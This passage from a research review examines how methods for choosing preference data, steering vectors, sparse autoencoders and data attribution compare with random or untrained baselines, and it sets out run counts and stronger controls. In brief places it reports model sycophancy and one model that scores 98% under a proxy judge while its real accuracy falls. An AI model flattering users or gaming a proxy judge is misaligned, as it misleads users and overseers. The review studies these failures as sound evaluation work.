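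More than half of DRTS's lead over random selection comes from the chat test, AlpacaEval 2, where it gained 18 points more. A language model scores that test and a language model also labelled the training pairs, so a bias common to both could explain part of the lead. It can't explain all of it, because DRTS also led by 8.7 points on truthfulness, 3.1 on mathematics and 2.2 on following instructions.

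The last row of the table is a reason for more caution about active learning. It shows the result of a rule that always pairs a response from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model with one from the 0.6-billion version and assumes that the larger model's response is better. The rule needs no labels, yet it improved DPO slightly more than DRTS did. Knowing the models' sizes was therefore enough to get much of the gain over random pairs. A fairer random baseline would draw one response at random from the large models and one from the small ones.

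However, the fixed rule trailed random pairs by almost 18 points on reward models, and it also did badly with two alternatives to DPO. A reward model trained only on the rule's pairs may learn to tell two writers apart instead of learning what makes a response good. DRTS and DeltaUCB worked well in all these tests and on three other sets of prompts, so they work in more settings than the fixed rule does. Random selection was much closer to them on reward models, which seem to depend more on variety.

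These gains are savings in labels. Each prompt still needs responses from 30 models, which takes far more computation than writing two.

### Selecting prompts with varied responses

Another approach is to select prompts that tend to produce such gaps. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) samples five responses to each prompt from a model and uses a reward model to estimate the probability that each response beats each of the others. The *preference variance* of the prompt is the variance of these probabilities. It is close to 0 if all the responses are about equally good, and it can't exceed 0.25.

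A simpler measure is the reward gap between the best and worst responses. Suppose one prompt's responses have rewards of 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3, and another's have 0, 0, 3, 3 and 3. Both prompts have a gap of 3, but the preference variance is 0.08 for the first and 0.12 for the second. A single odd response or reward-model error therefore affects preference variance less than it affects the gap.

Guo and colleagues support the measure with a theorem that bounds the gradient of the DPO loss for a prompt by a constant times the cube root of the prompt's preference variance. In the theorem, this variance is computed from the model's own implicit rewards, which are all zero at the start of training. Taken literally, the bound would rule out any first update, but DPO does learn from labelled pairs at that point, so the experiments are better evidence for the measure.

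They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on half of the prompts in each of two datasets, using either the highest-variance half or a random half. Three benchmark scores for each model and dataset give 12 comparisons. The high-variance half scored higher in 11 and tied in one, with an average lead of 1.6 points and a largest lead of 3.4. No comparison has error bars, but such a consistent direction is unlikely to be luck. About half the prompts in a random half are also in the high-variance half, which limits the possible lead.

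Choosing prompts with high variance also beat choosing prompts with a large reward gap in all six tests on two further datasets, by 1 to 2 points in win rate. This doesn't contradict *ActiveUltraFeedback*, because Guo and colleagues trained on the best and worst response to every prompt in these tests. Each pair therefore had the largest gap available for its prompt, and only the prompts differed.

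Guo and colleagues' most striking result is weaker than it looks because it lacks a random baseline. Training on the 10% of UltraFeedback prompts with the highest variance gave a win rate of 37.0%, compared with 36.4% for all the data and 24.2% before training. Small random samples did well in instruction tuning, so a random 10% might have done nearly as well here. Guo and colleagues also describe the labels in this test as human, whereas Melikidze and colleagues say a language model produced UltraFeedback's labels.

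### Active and random versions of the same learner

Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, give the cleanest comparison of active and random selection, although their reward models are for simulated robots. Each label records which of two short movements is better. They tested five ways of estimating uncertainty, each with random selection and with an active rule that picks the most informative comparison. Each learner started with 8 labels and received 60 more, from a pool of 150,000 pairs. They repeated this 12 times on each of 12 tasks.

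The table shows how much active selection improved the predictions for held-out preferences, averaged over the learning curve:

| Method of estimating uncertainty | Active minus random | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five networks | +0.12 | below 0.001 |
| Laplace approximation | +0.04 | 0.011 |
| Sampling the network's last layer | +0.03 | below 0.001 |
| Kalman filter (the new method) | +0.01 | 0.077 |
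| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 |

Active selection clearly helped three of the five. One passage in the paper states that it helped all five, but these tests don't support that.

The choice of learner often mattered more than the choice of pairs. The active Kalman filter scored 0.05 higher than the active ensemble but only 0.01 higher than the same filter with random pairs. Even with random pairs, then, the filter scored about 0.04 higher than the active ensemble.

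The labels in these tests came from a simulated judge that mislabeled roughly 5% to 15% of pairs. When the researchers switched to crowd-sourced human labels, no active version beat its random counterpart, and none of the learners predicted the labels well. They suspect the annotators had different preferences. If so, a selector that favors uncertain pairs would keep choosing pairs on which people disagree, and one more label can't resolve that disagreement.

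### How much headroom there is

The studies differ in what the selector could choose from and in who supplied the labels:

| Study | What the selector chose | Who wrote the responses | Who labelled them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oh and colleagues | Prompts and pairs | The model in training | Reward models and GPT-5 |
| Melikidze and colleagues | Pairs | 30 different models | A language model |
| Guo and colleagues | Prompts | The model before DPO | Mainly a reward model |
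| Zhao and Jun | Existing pairs | Various models, in advance | People |

Oh and colleagues suggest that selection adds little in online DPO because the model is already strong from pretraining and its own responses are already useful training data. The pretraining explanation is doubtful. Melikidze and colleagues also started from a strong pretrained model, with 8 billion parameters, and their choice of pairs changed the average gain from 1.6 points to more than 12. Some pairs can therefore improve a model much more than others even after strong pretraining.

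A more plausible explanation for Guo and colleagues' small gains over random selection is that they used the model's own responses. When 30 models of very different sizes answer the same prompt, the best and worst responses are far apart in quality, and a random pair often has a smaller gap. Responses from a single model are likely to be closer in quality.

Even so, limited headroom can't explain the losses to random selection. With GPT-5 as judge, random pairs raised the 7-billion-parameter model's win rate to 54.7%, while active pairs left it at 49.0%. Both methods had access to the same kind of responses, so an improvement was possible that active selection didn't achieve.

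The selector in online DPO also looked for large gaps, but it measured them with the model's own implicit rewards, while DRTS and DeltaUCB used a separate reward model trained on the judge's labels. Implicit rewards start at zero and afterwards reflect only what the model has learned so far, so a large gap in them may not be a large gap in quality. Running DRTS on responses from a single model would help to separate the two explanations, since it would change the pool but keep the same measure of quality.

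## How to compare an alignment method with a random baseline

An alignment method is a technique for making a model behave as its developers intend, such as choosing preference pairs or changing the model's internal activations. To test whether one works better than chance, researchers need a comparison that avoids the failures described in earlier sections.

### A test procedure

1. Fix the measure, the budgets and the smallest gain that matters before running anything. In the tests on large instruction pools, the best result came from a rule that the researchers devised after seeing the other scores, and it brought no real gain with their second model.
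2. Tune both arms equally. On CIFAR-10, better training removed most of the published gains. Settings that belong to the selector need the same care. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, a benchmark for methods that estimate the influence of training examples, added the same kind of random noise to every method's scores. The amount of noise could decide whether a method did better or worse than random selection.
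3. Repeat the random draw, with a new training seed each time. In online DPO, a single collapsed run probably produced an apparent 9.6-point advantage for active selection.
4. Test several budgets and pools. Difficulty scores beat random selection with half of CIFAR-10 removed and lost by more than 45 points with 90% removed.
5. Train a second model on the same selections. A text classifier trained on another model's choices scored almost 9 points below one trained on random data.
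6. Include selection in the cost. When Jiao and colleagues chose pretraining text for a 1-billion-parameter model, random selection gave an average accuracy of 46.7%. A gradient method reached 47.6% with 11 times the compute, and plain text search reached 47.5% with almost no extra compute.
7. Measure general ability beside the score that training optimises. One model in the online DPO study won 98% of comparisons under its proxy judge while its accuracy on standard tests fell by 5 points.

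### Stronger random baselines

A method can beat plain random selection because it happens to take more from a good source, avoid near-copies or select more long answers. Comparing it with a random baseline that has the same property shows how much of the lead that property explains.

| Baseline | How to build it | What a remaining lead measures |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced by source | Count the examples the method took from each source and draw the same numbers at random | The choice of examples within each source |
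| Deduplicated | Remove near-copies from the pool, then run both the method and random selection on the rest | Gains that don't come from avoiding repetition |
| Matched for length | For each selected example, draw a random one of similar length | Gains that don't come from length |

Suppose a method scores 54, plain random selection scores 50, and random selection with the method's mix of sources scores 53. Three of the four points the method gains over plain random selection then come from the mix, which a developer could set by hand.

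Matching for length also makes the two arms equal in total text, which can otherwise differ greatly. For instance, 10,000 examples from WildChat contain about 3.2 times as much text as 10,000 from OpenHermes.

A random baseline that copies the method's mix of sources can show whether the mix explains a win. A win explained by the mix still counts, because the method may have found a mix that nobody knew in advance. To decide whether to adopt a method, a developer needs a baseline that doesn't depend on the method's output, such as equal numbers of examples from each source. Matching the baseline to the method's selection on too many properties is also a mistake, because eventually only the selected examples fit, and the baseline then ties with the method no matter how good the method is.

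### How many runs a comparison needs

Let σ be the standard deviation between runs and δ the difference to detect. The number of runs per arm is approximately

n = 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)² / δ².

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The random runs on OpenHermes had a standard deviation of 0.92 points, which gives a variance of 0.846. Detecting a 1-point difference therefore takes 2 × 0.846 × 7.85 = 13.3 runs per arm, which rounds up to 14. Detecting a half-point difference takes 54 runs per arm.

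These numbers are rough because the 0.92 comes from only five runs. A 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation is about 0.55 to 2.6, which corresponds to 5 to 110 runs per arm.

A study that compares several methods with one shared random baseline can save runs by running the baseline more often than each method. With six methods, 20 random runs and 10 runs of each method give about the same precision for each comparison as 14 runs of the baseline and of each method, for a total of 80 runs instead of 98.

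Testing several methods also makes it more likely that the best score is due to luck. Suppose six methods are all exactly as good as random selection, and each gets one run. If their scores are independent and normally distributed, the highest will be on average 1.27 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 0.92 points, the best method will appear about 1.2 points better than random selection. Averaging five runs of each method reduces this false gain to about 0.5 points. Rerunning the best method with new seeds and reporting only the new runs removes it.

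### Random directions as a control for steering

Random baselines are just as useful for methods that don't select data. A *steering vector* is a direction that developers add to a model's internal activations to change its behaviour, for example to make it agree less readily with the user. Adding almost any large enough vector changes a model's output, so the natural control is to add a vector in a random direction.

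*Many Are My Names* (2026) tested 50 random directions at each of three layers, and 72%, 60% and 40% of them had visible effects. None brought out the model's assistant persona, the effect the paper attributed to particular features.

The comparison needs more than one random direction, because any single one may have an effect of its own. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) used a single random direction in an experiment on generated stories, and it lowered the measured behaviour by 6.6 points at one strength and 7.8 at another. The real steering directions still moved the behaviour by 18 to 34 points relative to that control.

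Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, used three kinds of control, with 20 directions of each kind for every steering vector. The vectors are average differences between the model's activations on examples that show a behaviour and on examples that show its opposite:

v = (1/N) Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻).

The first control was a random direction of the same length as the steering vector. The second used the same pairs of examples but swapped the two members of each pair at random. The third was a random direction scaled to disturb the model's output on unrelated prompts as much as the steering vector did. Across seven behaviours and four models, steering moved the probability of the targeted answer by 0.124 in the intended direction, while all three controls averaged close to zero.

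Raj had chosen the steering strengths to limit the damage on three standard benchmarks. At the 3-point limit, accuracy on a mathematics test that was not one of the three still fell by 10 points on average. The test had only 64 questions, and the fall was statistically clear in just 14 of 56 settings. Even so, this result is a good reason to include ability tests that were not used for tuning.

Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, object that ordinary random directions are a narrow control because, in the thousands of dimensions of a model's activations, they are nearly always almost perpendicular to the steering vector. They tested a steering vector against sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in Qwen3-14B, with 320 directions of each kind, all scaled to cause the same disturbance on unrelated prompts. The steering vector's average effect was 4.23.

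| Control | 95th percentile of effect | Draws that beat the real vector | Standard deviation of cosine with the real vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random direction | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.01 |
| Random, within the main directions of the activations | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.34 |
| Same pairs, randomly swapped | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.58 |

The vector beat the first two controls but failed against the third at the strict 1% level set in advance. However, many of the swapped directions were close to the real vector. A quarter had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with it, and the four that beat it were all above 0.8.

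The reason is geometric. Let dᵢ be the difference between the activations for pair i, and u the direction of the average difference. The standard deviation of the cosine is then approximately

A = rms(dᵢ · u) / rms(‖dᵢ‖),

where rms is the root mean square. If all the differences lie along one line, A is 1, and every swapped direction is either the real vector or its exact opposite. Adding more pairs doesn't help, because their number cancels out of the formula. Losing to this control is therefore only weak evidence that a vector is unspecific.

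This also changes how to read Raj's result. Swapped directions point forwards about as often as backwards, so their effects can average to zero even if many are strong. A study that uses this control should report the whole range of effects and cosines, not just the average.

### Random and untrained models as a control for interpretability

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from tens of thousands. Researchers hope that each direction, or *feature*, matches a concept the model uses. One common test is to have a language model describe what activates a feature, then check whether the description predicts when the feature is active.

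Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used untrained models as the control in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random parameters. In many settings, features from the random models got description scores similar to those from the trained models. Scores fell to near chance only when they gave each word a new random representation every time it occurred.

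A random network still passes on information about which word it received, and a feature that responds to one word is easy to describe. In later layers, only the trained models' features responded to a wider range of words, but the description score didn't reflect this difference. Two earlier studies, on one-layer language models and on chess, had found clear gaps between trained and random models. Heap and colleagues also found a gap in their smaller models, so this failure doesn't always occur.

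Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the SAE instead. Their baselines scored about as well as fully trained SAEs on descriptions (0.87 vs. 0.90), on recognising a concept from a single feature (0.69 vs. 0.72) and on editing one fact without changing others (0.73 vs. 0.72).

The closest match came from an SAE whose directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. This control is weaker than it sounds, because it lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees, enough to reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with any chosen direction perpendicular to the start. With fixed directions, the fact-editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, but the SAE could still match a trained one at recognising concepts (both scored 0.70 at one setting). These results therefore discredit the concept test most.

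Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs. Chanin (2026) later supported part of that criticism in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, after repeating each test five times on the same SAE. Two single scores had to differ by 3.93 standard deviations to count as reliably different. That was 0.035 for recognising a concept from one feature and 0.016 for descriptions. If these thresholds apply here, the 0.03 gap in concept recognition could be noise, while the 0.03 gap in descriptions is probably real. By the same rule, two single instruction-tuning runs would have to differ by 3.6 points.

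Chanin also trained four similar SAE designs with three seeds each. On many of the measures, a different design scored best for each seed. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that SAEs trained with limited compute were hardly more alike across seeds than random sets of directions, even though reconstruction seemed to have stopped improving.

### Text search as a control for data attribution

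*Training-data attribution* estimates which training examples caused a particular output. A simple alternative is text search, which finds the documents that share the most words with the question. Researchers can test causation directly by removing the top-ranked documents and retraining the model. As a control, they can remove the same number of documents at random, since losing any data may lower accuracy slightly.

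Text search had beaten attribution in some earlier benchmarks, where questions and source documents shared names. Jiao and colleagues replaced names in the documents, for example Microsoft with Google, so that the words no longer matched. With a 1-billion-parameter model, text search then placed 31% of the supporting documents in its top 50, while LESS, the best attribution method, placed 50%. When used to choose fine-tuning data, however, LESS was no better than the average of three random selections on any of three tasks.

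In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on invented facts, so they knew which documents the models had learned each fact from. Text search did well throughout because the documents contained distinctive words. TRAK, an attribution method, found about 90% of the right documents when each fact appeared in one document, but less than 10% when it appeared in 50.

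The success of text search showed that the evidence was in the documents, and Yu and colleagues found two reasons why attribution missed it. Only a few words in a document state the fact, and averaging over the whole document dilutes their scores. The usual training loss also gives little weight to words that the model already predicts well. If p is the predicted probability of a word, then

gradient of −log p = (1 − p) × gradient of −log[p/(1 − p)].

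At p = 0.99, the usual gradient is only a hundredth of the alternative on the right. Using the alternative loss and averaging only the highest-scoring words raised the share of documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. The alternative loss also helped in a removal test on a different dataset, where removing the documents TRAK ranked highest lowered accuracy by 40% instead of 8%.

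### Missing baselines in feature selection

The problem also occurs outside alignment, in unsupervised feature selection, which chooses which columns of a dataset to keep, such as which of 10,000 genes, without using labels. *Worse than Random* (Rajabinasab, Houle and colleagues, 2027) notes that papers in this field usually compare a new method only with older ones or with using every column. A method can win such comparisons and still be no better than choosing columns at random.

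One study compared eight methods with 100 random selections on each of 23 datasets. Overall, no method was significantly better than random selection for any of the five classifiers or for clustering. In individual comparisons, a method scored more than two standard deviations below the random average in 34% of cases and more than two above it in 21%. On images, several methods chose many neighbouring pixels that carried the same information, while random selection picked pixels from across the picture.

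Selection did beat random choice where there was a clear reason to expect it. On *madelon*, an artificial dataset with a few useful columns among 500, two simple methods clearly beat the random runs. A random choice of a few columns will usually miss the useful ones.

Rajabinasab and colleagues recommend reporting the mean and standard deviation of many random runs, and how many standard deviations each method is from that mean. When selections were small, the best and worst random runs differed by up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, so comparing against a single random run could make almost any method look good or bad.

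### When the average is the wrong measure

A rare but severe failure hardly affects an average score. Suppose one model gives dangerous advice once in 10,000 requests and another once in 50,000. A test of 1,000 requests will probably find no failures in either. Over 100 million requests, the first model will fail about 10,000 times and the second about 2,000. A selection method that led to the second model could be well worth using even if its average score only matched that of random selection.

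For finding rare failures, a random baseline needs no experiment. If failures occur at rate p, the chance that n random examples include at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If one example in 10,000 is a failure, a random sample of 1,000 has a 9.5% chance of including at least one failure, and a 95% chance requires about 30,000 examples. If a selector can narrow the search to a region where 1% of examples are failures, a random sample of about 300 from that region gives the same 95% chance. The fair score is the number of *distinct* failures found per label, since a selector might return fifty versions of the same failure.

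Random selection is often too easy to beat at finding unsafe training examples. Jiao and colleagues mixed fewer than 100 unsafe examples into 10,000 harmless ones and measured average precision, on which a random ranking would score about 0.01. The attribution methods and a simple comparison of hidden states scored between 0.37 and 0.99. When the harmless data included refusals of dangerous requests, the same methods scored between 0.23 and 0.60, while WildGuard, a ready-made safety classifier, scored 0.82, which makes it a more useful baseline here than random selection.

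Researchers still need to label some randomly chosen examples to estimate how common failures are. If 1,000 random examples contain no failures, the true failure rate is probably below 0.3%. A targeted search gives no such limit unless the researchers know each example's chance of selection and correct for it. A sensible plan therefore splits the labeling budget between random sampling and targeted search.

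Researchers should also compare the worst results after training or steering, such as the lowest 5% of scores or the error on the worst group. In the SteerCheck experiment, the vector had a large average effect, but on about 5% of questions it pushed the model at least 1.5 points in the wrong direction. By this measure it failed against all three controls. Luo and colleagues say they don't know how large an improvement this part of their test could detect.

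If the rare failure is a collapse in training, each run gives only one observation. In the online DPO runs by Oh and colleagues, about 6 in 81 collapsed with random selection and 3 in 81 with active selection. If these were the true rates, confirming the difference with 80% power would take about 600 runs per arm. Looking for the effect first in small models that collapse often would take less compute.
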